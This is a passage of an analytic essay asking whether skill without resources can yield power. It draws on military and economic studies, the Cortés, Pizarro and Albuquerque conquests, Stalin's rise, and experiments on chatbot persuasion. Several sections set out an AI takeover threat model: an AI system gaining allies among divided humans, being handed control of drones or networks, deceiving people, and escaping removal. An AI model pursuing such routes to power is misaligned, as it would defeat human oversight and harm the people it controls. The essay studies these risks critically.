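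Beckley's explanation is that a developed economy provides reliable equipment and the mechanics, managers and officers who can make the most of it. Money alone does not buy these, as Fascist Italy showed. In the mid-1930s, it spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it had less than 3 per cent of the world's manufacturing. It entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft and tanks that weighed three and a half tons. In Beckley's analysis, military spending per soldier made no clear difference once he accounted for development and the other factors.

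Beckley's results challenge Biddle less than they first appear to. Biddle describes what effective armies do, and Beckley explains which countries are likely to have them. If development helps armies mainly by making them more skilful, then it wins battles through skill, and development and skill are not competing explanations. Beckley's results do count against the idea that a poor society can easily produce a first-rate army through good doctrine alone, although North Vietnam and very few others have done so.

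### Fighting well and winning

An army that loses two soldiers for every enemy it kills can still win if it has three times as many soldiers. The casualty ratio is designed to measure an army's quality separately from its size, so it can't show that size is unimportant. Studies of who won give material a larger role. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2013) found that relative military capability was the best predictor of victory in wars between states, followed by wealth and then democracy. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) examined who won battles from 1600 to 1973 and, according to Biddle and Long, also found a larger role for superior material.

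Outcomes of whole wars have a different problem, a selection effect that hides much of the power that resources bring. A hopelessly weak state usually gives in without a fight, so wars happen mostly when the weaker side has something to make up for its weakness, such as greater determination. A state that gets its way by threat alone isn't recorded as having won a war. The materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars, but because of this selection effect, that doesn't show that resources hardly matter.

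The battle records are also poor. In 1984 reviewers checked 159 entries from an early version of the collection that Biddle, Long and Beckley later used, and found 67 per cent wrong and another 18 per cent questionable. The US Army corrected the errors it knew of, and Biddle and Long removed battles that appeared more than once. When Biddle and Long checked 33 entries themselves, they still found six that were off by at least a fifth. Nobody outside the company that compiled the data knows exactly how it chose the battles.

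Biddle and Long argue that random errors tend to hide real effects and are unlikely to create false ones. This is reasonable when a study tests one cause at a time, but less so when it compares several. If the figures for education are less accurate than those for income, for example, some of the effect of education will look like an effect of income.

### Oil wealth

Countries that depend on oil and gas revenue have high incomes without the industry that usually accompanies wealth, which helps to separate the effects of money from those of development. Plithides analysed over 200 battles fought between 1970 and 2020 and found that these states suffered more casualties than their enemies, even when they were richer and spent more per soldier.

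Plithides argues that energy exports raise wages and the value of the currency, so local factories can no longer compete. The army then has fewer technicians, engineers and suppliers to draw on. He estimates that this loss of manufacturing accounts for at least 70 per cent of the link between energy revenue and poor performance in battle. Saudi Arabia bought 315 American tanks in the 1990s and put 200 of them into storage because it had too few trained crews. In 1977 Libya had 1,200 modern tanks to use against Egypt but only 600 trained tank soldiers.

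Plithides calls the link causal, but his evidence comes from past battles, and oil states may differ from others in more than their lack of factories. For instance, oil money can help a ruler stay in power without much public support, and such a ruler has more reason to fear a capable army. Whatever the cause, the idle tanks show that resources can be almost worthless to an owner who can't use them.

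### An experiment with factories

Firms face a similar question, because some produce far more than others from the same machines and workers. The World Management Survey, which the economist Nicholas Bloom helped to found, interviews managers about how they monitor production, set targets and reward staff, and then grades their answers. Firms with higher grades tend to be more productive and more profitable. But profitable firms may simply find it easier to afford good management, just as rich countries may find it easier to afford good armies. The difference between well-managed and badly managed firms has two parts:

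observed difference = effect of management + difference that would have existed anyway

Surveys and battle records show only the total. An experimenter can remove most of the second part by choosing at random which firms get better management, because a random choice doesn't depend on a firm's wealth, location or owner's talent. The remaining differences are due to chance and tend to shrink as the number of firms grows.

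*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. The study covered only 17 firms, with 28 plants, but the firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in yearly sales. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, consultants spent a month examining every plant and recommending changes. They then spent four more months in the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms, helping them adopt 38 standard practices, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects every day and paying bonuses for good work.

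These plants had about half as many quality defects as before, and their output rose by 9.4 per cent. Their productivity, the amount they produced from given inputs, rose by 16.6 per cent within a year. The economists estimated that each plant gained about $325,000 a year in profit. The effect of good management may be larger than these estimates, because the comparison firms also received a month of diagnosis and advice.

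Many owners had never heard of some of these practices and did not believe that others would be profitable, so cost was apparently not the reason they had gone without them. When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned nine years later for *Do Management Interventions Last?*, they found that many practices had spread between plants of the same firm but few had spread from one firm to another. The plants in the original experiment had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used considerably more than the comparison plants did. The gap was 19.7 percentage points, according to a World Bank blog post by one of the economists.

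The experiment is much better evidence than any set of battles that skill in using resources has an effect of its own, because nobody can randomly assign tactics to armies. But it measured productivity, which doesn't give a factory the power to make anybody do anything. Its closest measure of success against rivals was how many plants the firms opened over the next three years. Those with better management opened more, presumably by selling cloth to willing customers.

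### Skill multiplied by resources

Economists usually write a firm's output as

Y = A × F(K, L)

where K is its capital, such as buildings and machines, L is its labour, F is what an ordinary firm would produce with them, and A is its productivity. Suppose that better management raises A from 1 to 1.166. A plant with enough machines and workers to make 1,000 rolls of cloth now makes 166 more. One that is ten times larger makes 1,660 more from the same improvement, and one without any machines still makes nothing.

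The invented villages of East and West show what this means for a conflict. East's grain surplus could feed 60 guards and West's could feed six. Let a village's strength be the number of its guards multiplied by their skill, where an ordinary guard has a skill of 1:

| | East | West | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides ordinary | 60 × 1 = 60 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 54 |
| Only West doubles its skill | 60 × 1 = 60 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 48 |
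| Both sides double their skill | 60 × 2 = 120 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 108 |

West's guards would have to be ten times as good as East's to match them, or a hundred times as good under Lanchester's square law, a well-known model of combat. If both villages hire the same instructor, East gets further ahead.

An AI system with great skill but few resources would at first be in a similar position to West or the consultants in Mumbai, whose advice enriched the plants' owners. A system that is good at running factories or planning battles would most strengthen the governments and firms that already have factories and armies. If it came into conflict with them, they could use similar systems against it, as in the last row of the table.

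Skill can also bring in more resources, though this takes time. Suppose that West manages its affairs so well that its strength grows by 20 per cent a year, while East's grows by 5 per cent. If West starts with a strength of 6 and East with 60, West overtakes East in the eighteenth year. East could use those years to copy West's methods, or to attack while it is still stronger. An AI system might be able to grow much faster than a village, but it would be in the same danger as long as others could see its resources growing and could still take them away.

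But it might not need to own any resources. By mid-2026 Ukraine's ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month, according to the Hoover essay. An army could give an AI system control of such machines to make better use of them. The system could then use weapons without having to earn, build or steal them. How much power that gave it over people would depend on whether the army could still take back control.

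## How small forces beat large ones: the Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with some 500 men. When his army destroyed the Aztec capital two years later, only about one in a hundred of its soldiers was Spanish, and most came from local cities that wanted the Aztecs gone. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. These campaigns come up in debates about AI because they seem to show that a group with hardly any resources can come to rule people who have nearly all of them.

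### Three conquests

Cortés landed in an empire of several million people. On his way inland he fought some peoples and allied with others, above all the Tlaxcalans, whose city-state had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The emperor Moctezuma let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and Cortés later took Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés defeated it and took over its soldiers. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The invaders fled on the night of 30 June, and between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died, according to the historian Camilla Townsend in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala, gathered more allies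 and captured Tenochtitlan the following year.

Pizarro arrived in Peru just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave the Incas orders through him. Then he killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet emperor, later escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not gain full control until 1572.

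Albuquerque had a narrower aim. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan to dominate trade in the Indian Ocean by holding its strategic ports, and by 1513 he had largely succeeded. He got more support from home than the other two, but in several battles his enemies had more cannon.

| Campaign | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, final attack in 1521 | 900 to 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 |
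| Pizarro, 1532 | 168 | Thousands in later campaigns | Tens of thousands |
| Albuquerque, 1506 to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Varied from port to port | Larger forces from several states |

### Kokotajlo's argument

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases to answer a claim he had heard from Grace and others, that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a would-be conqueror has to start out as something like a great power, or else grow faster than everyone else for a while. Its defenders may point to China, which is far more capable than any single human and still can't take over the world. Kokotajlo's argument runs roughly as follows:

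1. Three small forces quickly conquered regions with vastly more people and wealth.
2. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not by enough to explain the results.
3. They were also better at strategy and diplomacy, though again not enormously better.
4. They won despite knowing little about the regions they invaded and despite fighting among themselves.
5. An AI system could have advantages of about this size over people.
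6. A takeover by AI therefore doesn't require most of the world's resources, miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

To support the second premise, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He infers that the conquerors had another advantage, and his "non-expert guess" is that it was cunning, such as knowing when they could get away with breaking a promise and how to talk local rulers into joining them. He thinks they learned this from experience, since the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for a century and the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands.

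A single real case of a tiny force conquering an empire would refute the claim that it can't happen, though it wouldn't show that it happens often. But whether Cortés's conquest is such a case depends on who counts as part of his force. By 1521 his whole coalition was roughly as large as the Aztec army, so it did not have to overcome long odds. The conquest is therefore consistent with a weaker claim, that the winning side may need to match the losing side even if its leader supplies hardly any of its strength.

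### Smallpox

Many readers objected that disease had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. One critic cited estimates that diseases from Europe and Africa eventually killed 90 per cent or more of the native population, and argued that a civilisation hardly exists after such a loss. Kokotajlo replied that the survivors would still have been far stronger than the invaders. He estimates that Tenochtitlan had about a thousand soldiers for every Spaniard in Cortés's original force, so it would still have had about a hundred for each if it had lost 90 per cent of them.

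The disagreement is about whether an army's strength falls in proportion to its numbers. If the remaining hundred fight as well as before, Kokotajlo is right. But if the deaths also break the chain of command, so that only one survivor in a hundred still fights under orders, the two forces are evenly matched.

Far fewer than 90 per cent of the people of central Mexico died during the war itself. The historian Robert McCaa concludes in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed between a tenth and a half of them, perhaps near the middle of that range. Later epidemics, forced labour and other abuses raised the losses over the century to more than half, and to over 90 per cent in some regions.

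Smallpox did kill important leaders, however. Cuitlahuac, who led the Aztecs when they drove Cortés out, died of it after ruling for 80 days. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to establish their authority, but his young successor had no time to do so, and Cortés won over many of the towns one by one. Smallpox also killed leaders on Cortés's side, including Maxixcatzin, who had persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay loyal to Cortés. Cortés wrote that his allies then asked him to choose their new chiefs, which, if true, gave him authority over them.

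An epidemic can also do more harm when it disrupts a society. Nearly everyone in Mexico fell ill at once, so few people could fetch water or make bread, and many of the sick starved. McCaa compares this with an outbreak among the Hopi of the American Southwest in 1898 and 1899. About 6 per cent of infected people who accepted nursing died, compared with 74 per cent in a settlement that refused it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap supports the critic's view that losses can multiply when people can no longer help one another.

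The timing favours Kokotajlo. Smallpox came with the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés and reached Tenochtitlan only in September or October 1520. By then Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the city and seized its emperor, Moctezuma. But Kokotajlo also argues, in his follow-up *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before the disease arrived, and that claim relies on Cortés's own account. Townsend thinks Cortés was a guest until about April 1520 and seized Moctezuma only when the force sent to arrest him landed. The king of Spain could lawfully annex land only if its people submitted or lost a just war, so Cortés had a good reason to report an early surrender.

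In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common without epidemics. He also points out, correctly, that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, but that was the only one of the three campaigns in which the invaders took only ports. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then removed the limit after reading three histories. The limit was sensible for Mexico and Peru, because no one can say how the invaders would have fared there against a healthy population with secure rulers.

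### Whose war was it?

Historians now think it is misleading to ask how a few hundred Spaniards could defeat huge empires, as writers did for centuries, according to *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books. One of the books describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, in which the Spaniards were one party.

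The archaeologist David Carballo considers the invasion impossible without native help. In *Native conquistadors* (2021), he describes how the Tlaxcalans provided food, a refuge, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. They had fought Cortés for about 20 days before making a truce, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Carballo told the magazine that native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". Later Texcoco, the second most powerful Aztec city, changed sides. The chapter *The Spanish-Mexica War* reports that Texcoco gave Cortés the base from which he launched his ships onto the lake around the capital.

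In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall also rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires by themselves. According to HistoryNet's summary, he considers Cortés a mediocre captain who was lucky to survive a civil war among native peoples. Restall has since regretted even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often proposed the alliance.

Skeletons from Peru suggest that native people did much of the fighting there too. *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru* (Murphy, Gaither and colleagues, 2010) reports that 48 of the 258 people examined from two cemeteries near Lima had injuries from around the time of death. Several wounds matched guns or other European weapons, but most of the skull injuries probably came from clubs and maces, according to a passage quoted in *Francisco Pizarro’s Forgotten Army?* (Pringle, 2010). Spaniards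 may have picked up native weapons, as *Incas under fire* (Current World Archaeology) points out, and the cemeteries were already in use before the conquest, so we can't tell from the bones alone who the attackers were.

The Spaniards were still important. The Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them. Townsend argues that Spanish technology held the alliance together, partly through fear. Cortés burned more than ten villages before the Tlaxcalans made peace, and later destroyed towns that received messengers from Tenochtitlan. During the siege, many allies left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards. By Cortés's account, they came back after a ship brought more gunpowder and crossbows. They seem to have kept reassessing which side was likely to win.

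Winning the war does not explain how the Spaniards came to rule their own allies. Suppose a village called East has 60 guards, and three neighbouring villages have 25 each. The three hate East but don't trust one another enough to unite. A stranger arrives with six guards and persuades all three to follow him. Together they have 81 guards, enough to defeat East, though he brought only 7 per cent of them. Once East has fallen, any one of the three villages, with 25 guards to his six, could still throw him out.

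Unlike the stranger, Cortés could get more Spaniards by ship, and his allies misunderstood what Spain wanted. Carballo explains that powerful cities in the region usually taxed those they defeated but let them run their own affairs. The Tlaxcalans expected to gain from a change of overlord, but Spain was starting to impose direct rule. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but other peoples fared worse, and repeated epidemics left fewer of them to resist.

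### Horses, steel and ships

The second premise, that the conquerors' technology was only moderately better, is doubtful for the Americas. Townsend describes the Spaniards as nearly invincible on open ground. Native archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but Spanish metal armour stopped most of their arrows, while Spanish crossbow bolts went through native cotton armour. Three horses could turn a desperate situation for the Spaniards into a rout of their opponents. No Spaniard died of wounds in the first several weeks of Cortés's second campaign, despite numerous battles.

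Confined spaces took away much of this advantage. Defenders killed over 40 Spaniards in each of two ambushes in gorges, and hundreds more on the narrow causeways out of Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs also learned quickly. They made extra-long spears against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so gunners could not aim at them, and sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no powder for it.

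In a follow-up, Kokotajlo ranks horses first in importance, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and adds that the 13 small warships Cortés built for the lake may have been necessary for taking the city. Townsend gives more weight to ocean-going ships. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. Cortés had marched inland with 15 horses in 1519, and by April 1521 he had 86 horsemen.

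Townsend concludes that if Cortés had failed, some later expedition would have succeeded. If so, his cunning made little difference to the outcome, and Restall's low opinion of him supports that conclusion. Albuquerque is better evidence for Kokotajlo's second premise. He faced opponents who also had guns, and his advantages were mainly ships, armour and better cannon.

### What the invaders knew

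Even if Cortés was no genius, the Spaniards had learned a great deal from earlier expeditions. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Incas had known, they would not have let Pizarro past their defences, come unarmed to meet him, or obeyed Atahualpa after his capture. However, Kokotajlo graded his own predictions about this and relied on histories that William Prescott wrote in the 1840s. The historians in Dyck's review are trying to get away from Prescott's emphasis on brave and resourceful Spaniards.

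The Aztecs were well informed about what they could observe. Moctezuma had artists record the number of the Spaniards' men, horses and boats, and his messengers followed Cortés from town to town. But when he asked his scholars who the strangers were, they found nothing useful in their records. Europeans could read printed reports about the Americas, and Townsend counts the printing press among the technologies that won the war. The Europeans' advantage here was accumulated knowledge, not intelligence. The story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a returning god seems to have arisen decades later.

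Some apparent blunders may have been reasonable choices between bad options. Townsend argues that Moctezuma let Cortés into the capital because he knew the Spaniards won battles in the open. A fight with heavy losses just outside the city would have made him look weak and encouraged his subjects to rebel.

Deception still helped. Pizarro got close enough to seize Atahualpa by promising peace. The conquerors also gained respect by claiming to represent a mighty king who would send more men, though the king's officials had sent men to arrest Cortés. Cortés once presented an old, badly scarred musketeer to some local chiefs as a powerful being who would fight the Aztecs for them, and had the man fire shots in the air as he walked through the forest.

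Capturing a ruler helped most where his people kept obeying him. Inca commanders still followed Atahualpa's orders while he was a captive, but the people of Tenochtitlan ignored Moctezuma's appeals to stop fighting and chose a new leader.

### Expeditions that failed

Three famous victories may be a biased sample. Kokotajlo replies that he predicted a third case before he had heard of Albuquerque, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he was not choosing a few successes from a long list of attempts. He is right that three such conquests by neighbouring countries within a few decades are unlikely to be pure luck, but he dismisses the failures too quickly.

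In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's former captains, invaded the northern part of the Inca empire. According to Dyck, the expedition suffered disastrously in the Andean snow, then found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but lost it by 1556. A critic replying to Kokotajlo's follow-up adds that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China. Without a full list of expeditions, no one can say what share of them succeeded.

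The Maya case suggests that division helps an invader only up to a point. Cortés and Pizarro benefited because the empires they attacked had many resentful subjects and a single centre of power. Without that centre, they would have had to defeat or win over each community separately.

A Spanish failure in Virginia is the best evidence that knowledge mattered. Paquiquineo, a native convert to Catholicism, had been in Mexico when the Spanish Crown broke a pact with the local people and crushed the revolt that followed. In 1570 he went to Virginia as translator for a Jesuit mission. After the ships left, he led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II of Spain cancelled further exploration of that coast, according to The New York Review of Books. A small mission is much easier to destroy than an army, but Paquiquineo also knew from his time in Mexico what was likely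 to follow if he waited.

### An AI system with few resources

Only some of the conquerors' advantages were cognitive, and a clever machine would not automatically have the others.

| Advantage | Was it cognitive? | Did it depend on the defenders' disunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Horses, steel and ships | No, though using them well took training | No |
| Earlier exposure to smallpox | No | No, but epidemics made disunity worse |
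| Knowledge of earlier conquests | Yes | No |
| Deceiving and capturing rulers | Yes | No, it worked best where people obeyed one ruler |
| Winning allies | Yes, with force to back it up | Yes |
| Reinforcements by sea | No | No |

Allies made up for the invaders' lack of numbers, and winning them depended more on the defenders than any other advantage did. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, instead of one between humans and robots. In his scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Humanity is at least as divided as Mexico was in 1519, so an AI system could probably find governments or companies that wanted its help against a rival. People could also lose the ability to remove it long before it controlled most of them, just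 as Manco Inca's revolt failed decades before Spain fully controlled Peru.

But the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés after fighting him and seeing what his soldiers could do. An AI system without weapons could offer advice and make promises, but it would have no force like his horsemen to punish an ally who left. It would first have to get people to put it in charge of something dangerous, such as drones or computer networks. It would also need a substitute for the reinforcements that Cortés received by ship, or its allies could turn on it after the victory.

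The defenders' position also differs. People build AI systems, can test them before giving them any power, and know the history of Cortés's conquest. They will also have AI systems of their own, whereas the Aztecs had no horsemen to use against the Spanish cavalry. Kokotajlo replies that one AI system might win by being only somewhat better than the rest, as the conquerors were only somewhat better than their opponents. That comparison is weaker if Townsend is right that the Spaniards had a large technological lead. Finally, the Aztecs could not attack Spain and hardly knew it existed, but people know where the large data centres are and can switch them off if those who control them agree.

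## Authority, trust and persuasion

Atahualpa kept some power as Pizarro's prisoner because his commanders still obeyed him, whereas Moctezuma lost his when his people stopped obeying. Presidents, judges and chief executives also depend on obedience, since none of them could overpower the people who take their orders. Patel thinks most power is of this kind. If so, an AI system without soldiers or money might still gain a great deal of power if enough people obeyed it.

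### Fear, respect and office

Psychologists distinguish two ways of rising in a group. People can rise through dominance, by making others afraid, or through prestige, by having skills or knowledge that others respect and freely defer to. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) contrasts Henry Ford II, who humiliated employees and reminded those who contradicted him that "My name is on the building", with the investor Warren Buffett, whom business leaders travel to Nebraska to consult.

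Many animals have dominance hierarchies, but prestige is probably unique to humans, because it depends on learning from others. People who want to learn from the best hunter need to spend time near him, and they defer to him in return. They move their opinions closer to his, and sometimes do as he wishes even when they disagree. The "Big Men" who lead many small-scale societies have only this kind of influence. Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* describes them as leaders who can't coerce anyone and who keep followers only by using their skills to benefit those followers.

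An office is a role, such as judge or party secretary, whose orders people accept as legitimate whoever holds it. The holder also has power over people who reject the office's authority, because those who accept it can force the others to comply. A convicted burglar may reject the judge's authority and still go to prison, because the police and the guards accept it.

The police and the guards also obey partly because they expect their colleagues to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. An office can lose its authority in the same way. Suppose that each of the 60 guards in the invented village of East obeys the chief only if he expects at least 40 of the others to obey. If they all expect obedience, they all obey. If a rumour convinces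 them that only 30 will obey, none of them will, even though the chief and the pay have not changed.

### Strangers on the Moon

Cheng and colleagues tested whether fear and respect both bring influence in groups without formal positions. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member would earn $5 if it was good. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her".

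The psychologists asked both the students and outside observers who had been influential. They also calculated a score from the rankings themselves:

influence = −(|x₁ − g₁| + |x₂ − g₂| + … + |x₁₅ − g₁₅|)

Here x₁ is the student's private rank for the first item and g₁ is the group's rank for it. A student whose list the group adopted unchanged scores 0, and everyone else scores below 0.

| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
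|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers saw it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence, calculated from the rankings | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |

In these groups, the students whom others found intimidating affected the answer as much as the respected ones did, although some psychologists had argued that adults never gain influence by bullying. Only the respected students were well liked. When 59 other students watched two minutes of video from the groups while wearing an eye tracker, they looked about two seconds longer at a person for each extra point of dominance or prestige that person had on a seven-point scale.

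The high correlations in the table mostly concern reputation. Dominance and prestige together explained 84 per cent of the variation in how influential students seemed to their groups, but only 12 per cent of the variation in the calculated score. That score is also imperfect, since a silent student whose list happened to match the group's would get a high score. Fear was mild too, with an average dominance rating of 2.3 out of 7, and nobody in the room could dismiss or hurt anyone else.

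### Stalin and the party secretaries

Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922. Leon Trotsky, his main rival, had built the Red Army and was a much better speaker and writer. The secretary's work was largely administrative, but it gave Stalin a hold on the party:

1. The Secretariat kept files on party officials and assigned thousands of them to posts, including many of the secretaries who ran the party in the provinces.
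2. Provincial secretaries had a strong say in which delegates their regions sent to the party congress.
3. The congress elected the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee chose the party's leaders, including the General Secretary.

The historian Robert Daniels called this loop a "circular flow of power". Stalin was also well suited to exploit it, because he worked hard at administration, remembered people and chose his allies well. He joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin. By the end of 1929 he had defeated all four.

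Lenin, who had far more prestige than any of them, tried to prevent this. In notes he dictated in the winter of 1922–23, he warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power as General Secretary and proposed replacing him. After Lenin died in 1924, Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin keep the post because they were more afraid of Trotsky.

Stalin later ruled largely through fear. By Nikita Khrushchev's count, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. This is an extreme case of a common pattern, since office gives its holder the means to reward and punish. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich note in *Dominance in humans* that institutional authority tends to elicit dominance.

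We can't tell how much of Stalin's rise was due to running the Secretariat rather than to Stalin himself. Nikolai Krestinsky and Vyacheslav Molotov had run it before him without becoming dictators, so the post was not enough by itself. But each held it only briefly, while Lenin was still in charge. It is also unclear why the provincial secretaries supported Stalin. The historian James Harris argues that the Secretariat was too overworked to pick officials for their personal loyalty, and that many backed Stalin because he protected them from local rivals. Others may have simply preferred his policies. People also tell this story because Stalin won, and pay little attention to the many administrators who controlled appointments but never came to rule.

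### How persuasive chatbots are

AI systems hold no offices, and few people fear them enough to obey them, but they can persuade people by talking to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 19 language models argue for political positions with 76,977 British adults. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and their average rating was about 9 points higher than that of a control group that had no such conversation.

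| Change to the AI system | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then used it to choose between drafts. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Personal information made little difference, though many people had expected it to be the main danger.

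Persuasive systems made many factual claims, some of them false. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

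| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not clearly improve debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written in their place.

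AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The chat program also stopped people from pasting prepared text, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in a real campaign. All the persuaders were strangers who could only type, so a trusted friend or a good speaker talking in person might do better.

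Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the later experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### From a changed opinion to obedience

Someone who agrees more strongly with a policy may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

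The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. AI gained signatures largely by getting people to act on views they already held, which is useful to a campaign but is not power over others.

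AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants in one of the experiments with human experts could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

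Nobody has shown that a chatbot can get large numbers of people to follow a series of orders that require sacrifice. Giving away a few pence is a much smaller act than what soldiers or tax officials do for a government. Persuasion usually works by changing what people want, so it is not power over others in the strict sense. This distinction is less clear when the persuader lies, because people might refuse if they knew the truth. In the experiments with human experts, participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

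Persuasion can still win a candidate office, and so power over people who were never persuaded. Suppose a campaign gets a tenth of voters to talk to its chatbot, and 2 per cent of those switch from the other candidate. That moves 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2 per cent of all votes and changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election. Repeated conversations might do more, but it is hard to get people to sit through even one without paying them.

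If a chatbot helped a candidate win an election, the candidate would hold the office, not the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply persuasive AI could also gain influence, even if every campaign had equal access, because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for.

### Power that people hand over

An AI system might not need to persuade anyone to obey it if people delegate decisions to it for convenience. More than a billion people now use AI, and AI agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies. People keep the right to take back a task they delegate, but they may stop checking how the system does it.

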